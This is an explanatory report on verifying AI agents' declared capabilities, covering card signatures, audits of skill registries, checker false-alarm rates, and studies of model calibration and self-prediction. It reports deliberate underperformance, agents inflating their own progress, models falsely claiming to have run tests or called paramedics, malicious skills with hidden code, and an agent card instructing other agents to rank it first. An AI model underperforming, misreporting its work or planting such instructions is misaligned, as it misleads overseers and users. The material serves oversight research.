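The effect of an underestimate depends on how the overseer uses the entry. If a test understates how well the refund agent matches invoices, the marketplace pays for some unnecessary reviews. But the marketplace may leave out a safeguard it needs if a test understates the agent's ability to do something it shouldn't, such as changing a supplier's bank details. A system may also underperform on purpose, so a low score alone doesn't rule out an ability.

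An entry about what a system can't do therefore needs more detail than one about what it does well. Suppose a tester asks the refund agent 50 times to change bank details, and it fails every time. The result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 per cent in that set-up, and it sets no limit for other set-ups. The entry should list the prompts and tools the tester tried and the time spent, and it should read "not achieved in these trials" instead of "cannot".

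## How can anyone check that a declared description matches the system?

Suppose the marketplace rents its refund agent from a vendor. According to the vendor's file, the agent pays refunds of up to €500 and never changes bank details. Before relying on the file, the marketplace needs to know whether it is authentic, meaning that the vendor published it and nobody has altered it since. It also needs to know whether the claims are true, and whether they still describe the agent the vendor runs today. These questions need different evidence, because an authentic file can contain false claims, and even accurate claims can quickly become outdated.

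### What does a signature prove?

Authenticity is the easiest of these to check, because an A2A agent card can carry a digital signature. In the procedure the Agentic AI Foundation describes, the publisher's software first rewrites the card in a standard form, with fixed field order and uniform spacing, so that differences in layout don't matter. It then computes a hash, a short value that changes if even one character of the text changes, and signs the hash with a private key that only the publisher holds. The client standardizes and hashes the copy it received, then uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature matches that hash.

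If somebody changed the refund limit from 500 to 5,000 along the way, the check would fail. *Card signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, lists other changes that a signature exposes, such as an attacker redirecting requests to another server, removing a login requirement or adding abilities that the agent lacks. The client must already know which key belongs to the vendor, since an impostor can produce a valid signature with a different key.

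If a vendor lists abilities that its agent lacks, a signature on the description proves only that the vendor made the false claim. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) compares trusting signed agent software with assuming that a signed program contains no malware. A signature does help with honesty indirectly, because a vendor who has signed a false claim can't easily deny having published it.

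### Comparing declared and actual behaviour

Someone has to examine the system to find out whether its description is true. This is most practical when the buyer has the code, as with agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent loads to do a particular kind of work. Users and agents learn what a skill is for from its description, but its instructions and code determine what it does.

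Let D be the set of capabilities that the description declares and A the set that the instructions and code actually contain. For an invented refund skill, these might be:

- D = {read invoices, issue refunds, email suppliers}
- A = {read invoices, issue refunds, read stored passwords}

The undisclosed capabilities are those in A but not in D, written A ∖ D. The only one here is reading stored passwords. The unfounded claims, D ∖ A, are those in D but not in A, here emailing suppliers.

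The undisclosed capability is more dangerous, because the marketplace never agreed to let the skill read passwords. The unfounded claim also matters, because the marketplace may assume that suppliers are being told about refused refunds when they aren't. It may also have given the skill access to an email account that the skill doesn't need.

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) made this comparison for 49,943 skills from the registry of OpenClaw, an agent platform. It used a list of 29 capabilities, such as sending data over a network, deleting files and reading passwords. Code analysers and a language model identified which capabilities belonged in both sets for each skill. To limit invented findings, the software discarded any capability the language model reported without a matching quotation from the skill.

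The comparison produced 250,706 mismatches, and 80 per cent of the skills had at least one. Wu and colleagues classified the likely cause of 163,754 of these mismatches. They attributed 18.9 per cent to hostile intent and 81.1 per cent to developers' oversights, such as poor documentation or permissions left over from a template, although the second figure includes some ambiguous cases. They judged hostile intent the likely cause of 96 per cent of mismatches involving hidden instructions to the agent, compared with 10 per cent of those involving files. An overseer could therefore send most file mismatches back to the developer for better documentation and have a security specialist look at the hidden instructions.

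These counts are estimates. Two people checked 150 mismatches and both reached a definite answer on 122. The recorded evidence supported between 88 and 98 per cent of those, depending on how their disagreements are counted. Two language models not used in the extraction checked another sample and upheld only 61 per cent of the capability claims. Neither check covered the labels for intent, so the 81 per cent figure is less certain than the finding that mismatches are common.

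Wu and colleagues also used the comparison to look for malicious skills. In a test set of 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills, their system found 92.8 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.949 out of 1. However, 360 of the malicious skills were synthetic attacks that the researchers had generated with published methods. The results on real-world skills are a better guide to how the system would do in practice. It found only 28 of the 44 real malicious skills, and its F1 score on that part of the test was 0.68.

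The comparison still helped, because the same language model found only 14 of the 44 when it simply audited each skill in one pass. One real skill was described as a presentation editor and declared only file access, but a line of disguised code gave an outside computer control of the user's machine. The model rated the skill safe even when given the comparison results. The system flagged it only because a fixed rule overrode the model when the code contained certain dangerous combinations.

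### Why do audits find such different mismatches?

In *SkillConsist*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied far fewer skills but had people review every one. They took the 500 most downloaded skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry, and 133 from a collection built to study attacks. Two reviewers labelled each skill, and a third settled disagreements. They found mismatches in 319 of the 633 skills, including 259 of the 500 popular ones.

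The reviewers also recorded conflicts, in which the description and the code cover the same behaviour but differ in the details. If the refund skill's description gives a limit of €500 but its code allows €5,000, "issue refunds" is in both D and A, so comparing the sets does not reveal the conflict.

| | Wu and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 49,943 | 633 |
| Who identified the mismatches | Software | Human reviewers |
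| Skills with a mismatch | 80% | 50% |
| Total mismatches | 250,706 | 442 |
| Undisclosed behaviour | 54% | 9% |
| Unfounded claims | 46% | 49% |
| Conflicting details | Not counted | 41% |

The two studies probably differ so much in how much undisclosed behaviour they found because they compared different units. Wu and colleagues checked for separate technical capabilities, so a skill that offers to summarise reports might be counted as a mismatch for not declaring that it writes temporary files. Meng and colleagues checked whether a group of steps carries out something the description promises, so writing a temporary file could count as part of summarising a report. The first method is useful for setting permissions, which have to cover every technical step, and the second for judging whether a description would mislead a buyer.

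Other audits show how much the result depends on what counts as a failure. In *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), over 90 per cent of popular ClawHub skills failed an audit that also screened for malicious patterns and risky combinations of skills. Guo and colleagues also cite a comparison of 10,240 MCP servers that counted only undocumented high-risk operations and found them in about 13 per cent of the servers.

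Meng and colleagues' software is designed to automate the reviewers' work. It builds one graph of declared behaviour and another of implemented behaviour, then looks for connected steps in one that match a behaviour in the other. It can report a behaviour as missing only after showing that it has searched every place where the behaviour could be. Without this requirement, false reports rose from 278 to 5,039, because failing to find a behaviour is weak evidence that it isn't there.

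Of the skills the software flagged, 86.9 per cent had a mismatch, and it flagged 89.0 per cent of all the skills that had one. It was much worse at identifying what the mismatch was. Only 67.6 per cent of its specific findings were correct, and it found 257 of the 442 mismatches. An overseer could use it to decide which skills a person should read, but shouldn't rely on its explanation of what is wrong.

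### Screening agent cards

The marketplace usually can't see a rented agent's code, so it can't work out A. It can still check the card's text for signs of manipulation. Text written to influence the language model that chooses an agent can affect the choice before the agent has done any work.

*We Have All the Cards* searched 36.1 million internet domains for public agent cards and found 310 valid ones, fewer than one per 100,000 domains. Agents that companies use only internally would not appear in this count. Two people labelled the cards, settling their few disagreements by discussion, and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. One card's advertising copy included an instruction for other agents to make this agent their top recommendation. The study groups such manipulations by whether their purpose is to influence which agent a client selects, misrepresent what an agent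 can do, or avoid detection.

Because so few bad cards were available, the researchers made ten altered versions of each of 60 benign cards, then asked nine language models to classify the altered cards and the originals. The best checker, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0 per cent of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of the originals. On another set of 260 entirely synthetic cards, the nine checkers caught between 25.8 and 92.3 per cent, although they all had the same instructions. A statement that "an AI checker approved this card" is therefore worth little unless it names the checker.

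Even the best checker would raise mostly false alarms if altered cards were rare. Suppose it screens 10,000 cards, of which one in 100 has been altered:

- Correct alarms: 100 × 0.970 = 97
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.017 ≈ 168
- Share of alarms that are false: 168 ÷ (97 + 168) ≈ 63 per cent

The checker could still be useful. A person would have to read only the 265 flagged cards instead of all 10,000, and only three altered cards would get through. But if software automatically rejected every flagged card, it would shut out 168 agents with unaltered cards along with the 97 whose cards were altered.

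The share of alarms that are false could easily be higher. The 1.7 per cent rate comes from a single false alarm among 60 cards, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent. On the 310 cards from the internet, the same checker wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign cards, or 5.0 per cent, and caught 25 of the other 28. At those rates, about 85 per cent of its alarms would be false if one card in 100 were bad.

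When bad cards are rare, a checker with fewer false alarms can be the better choice even if it misses more bad cards. On the internet cards, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 23 of the 28 bad cards and wrongly flagged only two benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the benign cards. Under the same assumption, 46 per cent of Gemini's alarms would be false, compared with 98 per cent of Claude's.

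A card that passes a review of its text may still be untrue. If the vendor writes "matches invoices in Polish" in plain, modest language, nothing in the text will look suspicious, even if the claim is false. To check it, the marketplace would have to test the agent on some Polish invoices.

### From unverified to formally proved

Buyers need a record of how much checking has been done. Metere proposes giving every skill one of four verification levels. The level also determines when a person must approve an irreversible action, such as sending an email or making a payment.

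| Level | Basis for trust | When a person must approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Always |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of permitted actions | Only if the action is outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test in which agents try to cause damage | Only if the action is outside the list |
| Formal | Software has proved that the skill stays within the list | Only if the action is outside the list |

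The aim is to save people's attention for skills that nobody has checked. But the step from "unverified" to "declared" is very large. A clerk would have to approve every refund if the refund skill were unverified. Once it was declared, it could pay suppliers by itself because one reviewer had read it and found nothing wrong. The presentation skill shows how easily a reader can miss a single line. "Declared" is a reasonable level for actions that do little harm, but the marketplace should require a higher level for payments.

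The "tested" level requires every change the skill makes to match an approved action in the log, and every action logged as completed to match a real change. This would expose a payment that bypassed approval or went to a different supplier from the one approved. Metere ran 27,000 simulations, some with a planted fault, and the check made no mistakes, but the result is less impressive because the planted faults were of the four kinds that the check catches by definition. The check compares the type of action and its target but not the content, so a refund of €450 instead of €45 to the right supplier would pass.

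In the first paper, Metere called the "formal" level aspirational. A second paper, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026), proposes a way to reach it. The method treats a skill's code differently from the language model that uses it.

Code is a fixed text in a language with exact rules, so an analyser can go through it without running it and list the effects it could have, whatever the input. If the analyser can't rule out an effect, it includes that effect in the list. A sound analyser therefore lists every effect that can occur, though it may also list some that never do. If every listed effect is permitted, the code can't go beyond its permissions.

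Metere's example is a skill that downloads and summarises web pages. Its declaration lists contacting one website and reading stored copies of the pages. The analysis shows that the skill also writes those copies to disk, which the declaration omits. The operator can add this to the declaration or change the code.

Nobody can analyse the language model in this way, so Metere assumes it might request anything. Software between the model and its tools rejects every request that is not on the list. A further check searches for any sequence of requests, up to a set length, that would make the log differ from what happened.

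The proof is only as reliable as the tools that produce it. Metere's published program searches the code for known patterns instead of using the full analysers that the paper describes. This search can miss an effect that a developer has written in an unusual way, so passing it is weaker evidence than a proof. The method also doesn't prevent the model from revealing confidential information in an ordinary message, since that requires no permission.

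A proof could establish what the agent can access, but not how competent it is. Proving that the agent always picks the right invoice would require an exact definition of "right" for every invoice a supplier might send, including misspelt and contradictory ones. It would also require deriving the model's answer in every case from billions of learned numbers, whereas the code's effects follow from rules that programmers can read. Testers therefore have to estimate competence from a sample of claims.

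An operator can move some parts of a task from the model into ordinary code, whose behavior can be proved. For example, the operator could prove that the payment software never pays more than €500 or never pays the same claim twice. These guarantees limit the damage from the model's errors but don't show how often it makes them.

### Is the record still current?

A signature remains valid after a client has stored the card or received it through a registry, which AG2 presents as an advantage. For the same reason, a signature from March will still be valid in December, even if the vendor replaced the model in June.

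A buyer can check a skill by comparing its hash with that of the tested version. Metere ties each test result to the hash of the exact version tested, so any edit invalidates the result. Once the software has encountered a newer signed version, it also rejects older ones, which stops an attacker from bringing back a version with a known fault. If an agent tries to edit a skill it has loaded, the attempt counts as an irreversible action and needs approval, and somebody has to verify the edited skill before the next session. For skills verified at the formal level, the software repeats the proof each time it loads the skill.

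Fingerprinting works only for files the buyer holds. A rented agent runs on the vendor's computers, so the marketplace can't fingerprint it. The marketplace could ask the vendor to report every change and put an expiry date on each claim, but it would still depend on the vendor's honesty.

The marketplace could also test the agent each week on 50 fresh claims for which clerks have already found the right invoice. At 94 per cent accuracy, the agent should make about three errors. An alarm set at eight errors would go off by chance in fewer than one week in 100, but in about four weeks out of five if accuracy had fallen to 80 per cent. It would usually miss a fall to 90 per cent, so the marketplace would have to combine several weeks' results to detect a smaller decline.

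## Can a model predict its own successes and failures?

A weekly test of 50 claims takes up clerks' time and reveals little about the claim the agent is handling now. The marketplace could instead have the agent state, for every claim, the probability that it has found the right invoice. Software could use these probabilities to decide which claims a person should check, but only if the agent is right more often when it states a higher probability.

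### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the refund agent handles ten difficult claims and gets five of them right.

| Claim | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 98% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 85% | 82% | 81% |
| Outcome | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match its actual success rates. The agent's estimates average 90 per cent, but it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, so it is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

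Discrimination is the tendency to give successes higher probabilities than failures. The five right claims and five wrong ones form 25 pairs. In 23 of them the right claim has the higher probability, so the AUROC is 23 ÷ 25, or 0.92. In the other two, claim D, which the agent got wrong, has a higher probability than E and F, which it got right.

A program that skipped review whenever the agent stated at least 80 per cent would let all five errors through. But a clerk with time to check only five claims could choose the five with the lowest probabilities and find four of the five errors. Subtracting 40 points from every estimate would correct the average without changing the order. An agent that stated 50 per cent for every claim would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its estimates would not help the clerk choose which claims to check.

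### Forecasts on coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measured both properties in Llama, GPT and Claude models. The researchers first showed each model 1,140 Python tasks and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the tasks in a separate run. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances.

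Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success. More capable GPT and Llama models were no better at forecasting than less capable ones. More capable Claude models overestimated less and ranked tasks better, but most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several other models.

In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in turn, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for an incorrect one. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so the model could solve half the tasks overall. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining every contract, while perfect foresight would earn an average of $4.50 per sequence. The researchers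 told the model the result of each contract it accepted and instructed it to treat a failure as a sign of overconfidence.

Even so, every model's average estimate stayed above 50 per cent. GPT-4.1's estimates barely moved, and its profit remained close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from failure. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half of its offers, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

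The models that improved earned more because they accepted fewer contracts. They hardly got better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. If each of the ten refund claims were a $1 contract, an agent that accepted every claim with a confidence above 50 per cent would take all ten and earn nothing. If it accepted only those at 90 per cent or above, it would take six, get five right and earn $4, even though it ranked the claims in the same order.

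The models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. A rational agent accepts a contract when its estimate exceeds some threshold, which may depend on its profit so far. Barkan and colleagues found the thresholds that best fitted each model, and these predicted nearly all of its choices. They then worked out how much the model valued money. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

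p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the profit so far and u(w) is its value to the model. If the threshold were 80 per cent, for example, losing a dollar would count four times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense, which explains why a small fall in their estimates could lead to a large fall in the number of contracts they accepted.

Calling this "rational" is generous. Any threshold between 0 and 100 per cent implies that more money is better, and the models could easily keep their estimates and decisions consistent because they gave both in the same reply. Still, the result suggests that the stated probabilities have some bearing on the decisions.

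There is also evidence of a usable signal from a game in which models don't state a probability. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* let models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, then compared these choices with whether the model had answered the same question correctly before. The best score was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Part of that may come from surface cues such as question length.

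Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls and estimated its chance of success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten had significantly better discrimination at the end than after the first call. In the Sonnet models, discrimination rose at first because their estimates climbed quickly on tasks they went on to solve, then fell as their estimates for the other tasks gradually rose too. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

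### How large is the gap?

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three models that were at the frontier around the start of 2026. For each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, one agent wrote a fix and a second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance that the fix worked. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

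| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after seeing the fix | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after seeing the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work seems to have made the ranking slightly worse, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the estimate before the attempt was 45 per cent because the right name for a browser setting was hard to find without outside documentation. The estimating agent raised this to 82 per cent after reading a plausible-looking fix, but the fix failed.

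A second prediction from another company's model would have added little. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction for 87 per cent of tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

Calibration improved somewhat when Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but each check cost more than twice as much. For the GPT model, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes by about the same amount. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have had much the same effect at no extra cost. For the other two models, estimates fell further on the bad fixes, so those agents may have found some of the bugs.

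### Have newer models improved?

More capable models are sometimes better calibrated. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, with two small models on command-line tasks. The models gave their estimates after reading only the task description.

| Model | Overconfidence on TBLite | Overconfidence on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) |
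|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. The stronger model may look better calibrated without having any better sense of its limits. If models are optimistic about nearly everything, the ones that succeed more often will make more accurate predictions. On one task, for example, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

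*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a November study of robots in a simulated home, includes the most recent models with published results. It gave eight models 100 tasks each, such as finding bread and eating it. In about half the runs, the software secretly interfered, for instance by making the robot drop what it was holding. Before each task, the model predicted which of the task's requirements it would meet and stated its confidence that the prediction was exactly right.

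| Model | AUROC | Calibration error, in points | Calibration error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 35 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 34 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 26 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 34 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 49 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 55 | 13 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.77 | 40 | 10 |

All eight models were overconfident, but they all ranked their forecasts clearly better than chance. GPT-6 Luna ranked its forecasts best but had more than twice the calibration error of GPT-6.1 Terra, so an overseer has to measure ranking and calibration separately. None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, and results from smaller related models are a poor substitute. Within their respective families, Terra performed its tasks and judged its progress better than Sol, and Haiku did both better than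 Sonnet.

The models were also poor at noticing setbacks. In one run, the robot dropped its bread, which lay in plain view on the floor. The model reported, with 88 per cent confidence, that the robot had probably eaten the bread because its hand was empty. False reports of progress like this one tended to raise the model's confidence that it would finish the task.

### When does confidence become informative?

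A warning of failure is most useful early, before an agent has spent hours on a hopeless attempt. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for early warnings in long research tasks, where agents search the web for obscure facts or answer expert-level questions. They tested five open-weight models in August 2026 and recorded a confidence score at every step. The score's average AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through a task, still below 0.70 at 90 per cent of the way, and 0.85 at the end. Measures based on the probabilities of the model's words did no better.

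Li and colleagues think an agent's early confidence is a poor guide to its result mainly because agents keep changing direction. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its first searches used only the ambassador clue, and its confidence of 65 to 70 per cent was in an approach it soon dropped. On the hardest English-language benchmark for web search, 87 per cent of attempts contained at least one such switch. After the last switch, confidence predicted the result much better.

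Coding was a partial exception. On command-line tasks, three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. An agent that has already changed files can't abandon an approach as freely as one that has only read web pages, so its early confidence may better predict the outcome.

The AUROC of 0.85 is much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. This may be because the agents had different evidence. A research agent can check a name against every clue in the question, whereas the code reviewer had to judge a fix without running it. Without such a check, an agent can stay optimistic despite very poor results. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its program scored about 17 points against a baseline of 3,395.

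How well an agent's scores predict failure also depends on what they are ranking. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to forecast failure. It reports that a small agent without this training had an AUROC of 0.88 when comparing different tasks and 0.65 when comparing attempts at the same task. The agent could tell hard tasks from easy ones but was much worse at recognising when an attempt was going badly. For the refund agent, the first ability is more useful because a clerk has to choose among different claims.

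### Can a model rate a skill in general?

A record needs a success rate for each kind of task, and an operator could ask the model for one. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, using GPT-4o and three other models of its generation. The models had to predict one column of a data table from the others, for example in medical or financial records. The researchers also described each task to the model and asked it to rate its skill or predict its own score. These ratings were a less reliable guide to performance than the models' probability estimates for individual cases. Estimates closer to 0 or 100 per cent tended to be more accurate, even when the percentages were poorly calibrated.

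Performance on one task also poorly predicted performance on related tasks. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o mini's performance, and differences between questions about the same data accounted for the rest. An agent that matches invoices well may therefore be bad at spotting duplicates among the same invoices.

Newer agents also misjudge how they compare with other systems. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave agents access to specialist models, one of which was worse at astronomy questions than the agent's own model. The agents rarely declined to use it, possibly because they never tested their own answers. They also overestimated their final scores on average, but by less when they had more information about the task.

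### False claims about tools and powers

Besides misjudging their competence, models also misstate what they can access. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) gave eight models the role of an assistant at a place such as a water park, bar or restaurant, without specifying what the assistant could do. When told about injuries and disputes, the models claimed in many of the 13,600 sessions to be taking action in the physical world. They promised to call the police or send paramedics, and one, playing an assistant on a plane, offered to "gently fan your arm with my hand".

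The rate of false claims depended heavily on who described the incident and what kind of incident it was. When someone injured in a bar fight described it alone, Claude Sonnet 5 made a false claim in 1 per cent of sessions and GPT-5.6 in none. When the two people involved argued in front of the model, the rates rose to 99 and 61 per cent. When one person described violence by a partner, none of the eight models made a false claim, and they usually referred the person to a crisis line. Lee suggests that developers have trained models to respond to domestic violence but not to a bar fight.

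Lee's strict definition counts even an offer to "help contact venue management", which a real bar could easily make true by connecting the assistant to a phone. Some replies may also have been a kind of role play. But an injured customer who believes the assistant has called an ambulance may not call one.

The coding assistant that O'Brien and colleagues studied had no tools, yet it made similar claims about its work. It told one user that it had "tested" some code against another website. Another user linked to a weather dataset, and the assistant guessed the column names in the program it wrote. When the program crashed, the assistant told the user to check the data. It explicitly admitted a limit in 36 per cent of conversations where users expected it to run code, and in 25 per cent of those where they expected it to read a web page. Those were old models, but Lee's results from mid-2026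 show that the underlying problem remains.

A model's weights don't record which tools an operator has connected. The model's only information about them is the text that the harness supplies, which may be incomplete or out of date. Suppose the marketplace raises the limit in its payment software from €500 to €5,000 but forgets to update the agent's instructions. If a clerk asks the agent for its limit, it will probably answer €500, even though the software will let it pay up to €5,000.

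Software should therefore fill in the access entries from the system that grants the permissions, as Elsayed and Jones propose. A permission setting stays the same however a question about it is worded. The configuration file can also have gaps, so the operator should check it with a few harmless calls. The agent's own answer can serve as a limited cross-check. If it describes a tool that isn't in the configuration, either the tool doesn't exist or the list is incomplete, and someone should find out which.

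### Which uses survive poor calibration?

Ranking is the safest use of a model's estimates, because it depends only on their order. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 claims and gets 60 wrong, and the clerks have time to check 200. A random 200 would contain about 12 of the errors. The 200 with the lowest confidence would contain about 18 if the AUROC were 0.6, and about 36 if it were 0.8. (This assumes that the scores for right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width.)

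Even at 0.8, the other 800 claims would contain about 24 errors. This 3 per cent error rate is above the 1.9 per cent at which review starts to save money. The marketplace can use the ranking to decide what clerks read first, but it shouldn't assume that everything further down the list is safe.

The marketplace also has to measure the AUROC on its own claims. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the equivalent figure ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 and was usually higher where the model was good at the task, so the ranking may fail on unfamiliar invoices, where the marketplace needs it most. The AUROC is hard to measure for a good agent because the agent makes few errors. Two hundred logged claims would include only about 12 errors, so a measured AUROC of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value from roughly 0.65 to 0.95.

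An agent's confidence at the end of a long task can be useful for deciding whether to start again. Li and colleagues treated final confidence below 90 per cent as a predicted failure. This rule caught 76 per cent of failures, and 88 per cent of its predicted failures were correct. Applied at the halfway point, it predicted failure for nearly every attempt. Restarting after low final confidence also produced more correct answers than making the agent pause and reconsider whenever its confidence dropped along the way, and took a similar number of steps.

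Operators can also correct the estimates against logged outcomes. Yang and colleagues did so with the formula

corrected q = σ(a × logit(q) + b),

where logit(q) is the logarithm of the odds, σ turns the result back into a probability, and a and b come from past results. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a stated 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes odds of about 4.4 to 1, or 81 per cent. The correction cut the calibration error of all eight models on tasks that had played no part in choosing a and b.

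The remaining error of 7 to 13 points is far too large for deciding which refund claims can skip review, although some of it may be noise from testing on only 100 tasks. Correction also does not improve the ranking. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether its last action had made progress, its AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing. Correction reduced its calibration error to 0.03 points, but only by giving all its reports almost the same confidence.

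A record can keep the agent's estimate and the correction side by side:

```json
{
  "about": "competence",
  "claim": "this refund matches invoice 2291",
  "stated_probability": 0.99,
  "corrected_probability": 0.93,
  "correction_based_on": "400 randomly chosen claims, October 2026",
  "configuration": "model-a version 4; refund-desk 2.1",
  "supplied_by": "model; corrected by operator"
}
```

The correction holds only for the configuration that produced the logged outcomes. After an update, the software should leave the corrected field empty and send claims to review until clerks have checked a new random sample.

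## When a model describes its own behaviour, is it describing itself?

The marketplace may also want to know how the refund agent would behave in an untested situation, such as a supplier threatening to leave unless the agent pays at once. Suppose it asks the agent, which answers that it would refer such a case to a person about 80 per cent of the time, and later tests show that it does. The answer is correct, but it may not rest on anything about this agent in particular. A stranger could correctly guess that a driver stops at red lights, because nearly all drivers do. Language models learn from a great deal of text about AI assistants, so a model could predict its own behaviour quite well by describing how assistants usually behave.

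Whether a model is describing itself or AI assistants in general matters to an overseer when the model is unusual. If a mistake in training has left one agent prone to giving in to threats that other agents resist, a general description of AI assistants won't reveal that weakness.

### Telling self-knowledge from general knowledge

Researchers can test whether a model is describing itself by also asking it the same question about AI agents in general. If that answer predicts the model's behaviour equally well, asking the model about itself added nothing. Researchers can also ask other models about themselves and see whether their answers fit the first model too, or predict the first model's behaviour from what other models did in the same situations. A model has privileged access to its own behaviour only if its answers about itself predict that behaviour better than these alternatives do.

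Here are some invented figures for how often the refund agent refers a case to a person:

| Situation | Actual rate | Agent's answer about itself | Agent's answer about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two invoices disagree | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| The supplier insists on payment | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| The supplier threatens to leave | 50% | 85% | 60% |

Correlation measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the actual rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both sets of answers have a correlation of 1, so the agent's answers about itself are no better than the general answers at showing where it is likely to give in. Its answers about itself are also too favourable to the agent, averaging 90 per cent when the true average is 70, while the general answers average 75.

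### Models trained to predict themselves

The best early evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025). They gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of the reply it would write. For example, a model that would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo" should say that the second character of its reply would be "o". They also asked whether the reply would be an even number, or would favour the option that makes more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

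Before they were trained to predict their own behaviour, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt left out of the training. They also trained other models to predict that model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
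|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training also changed its replies to other prompts, but included no new examples of self-prediction. On the prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept describing the old behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then reads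 off the property it was asked to predict.

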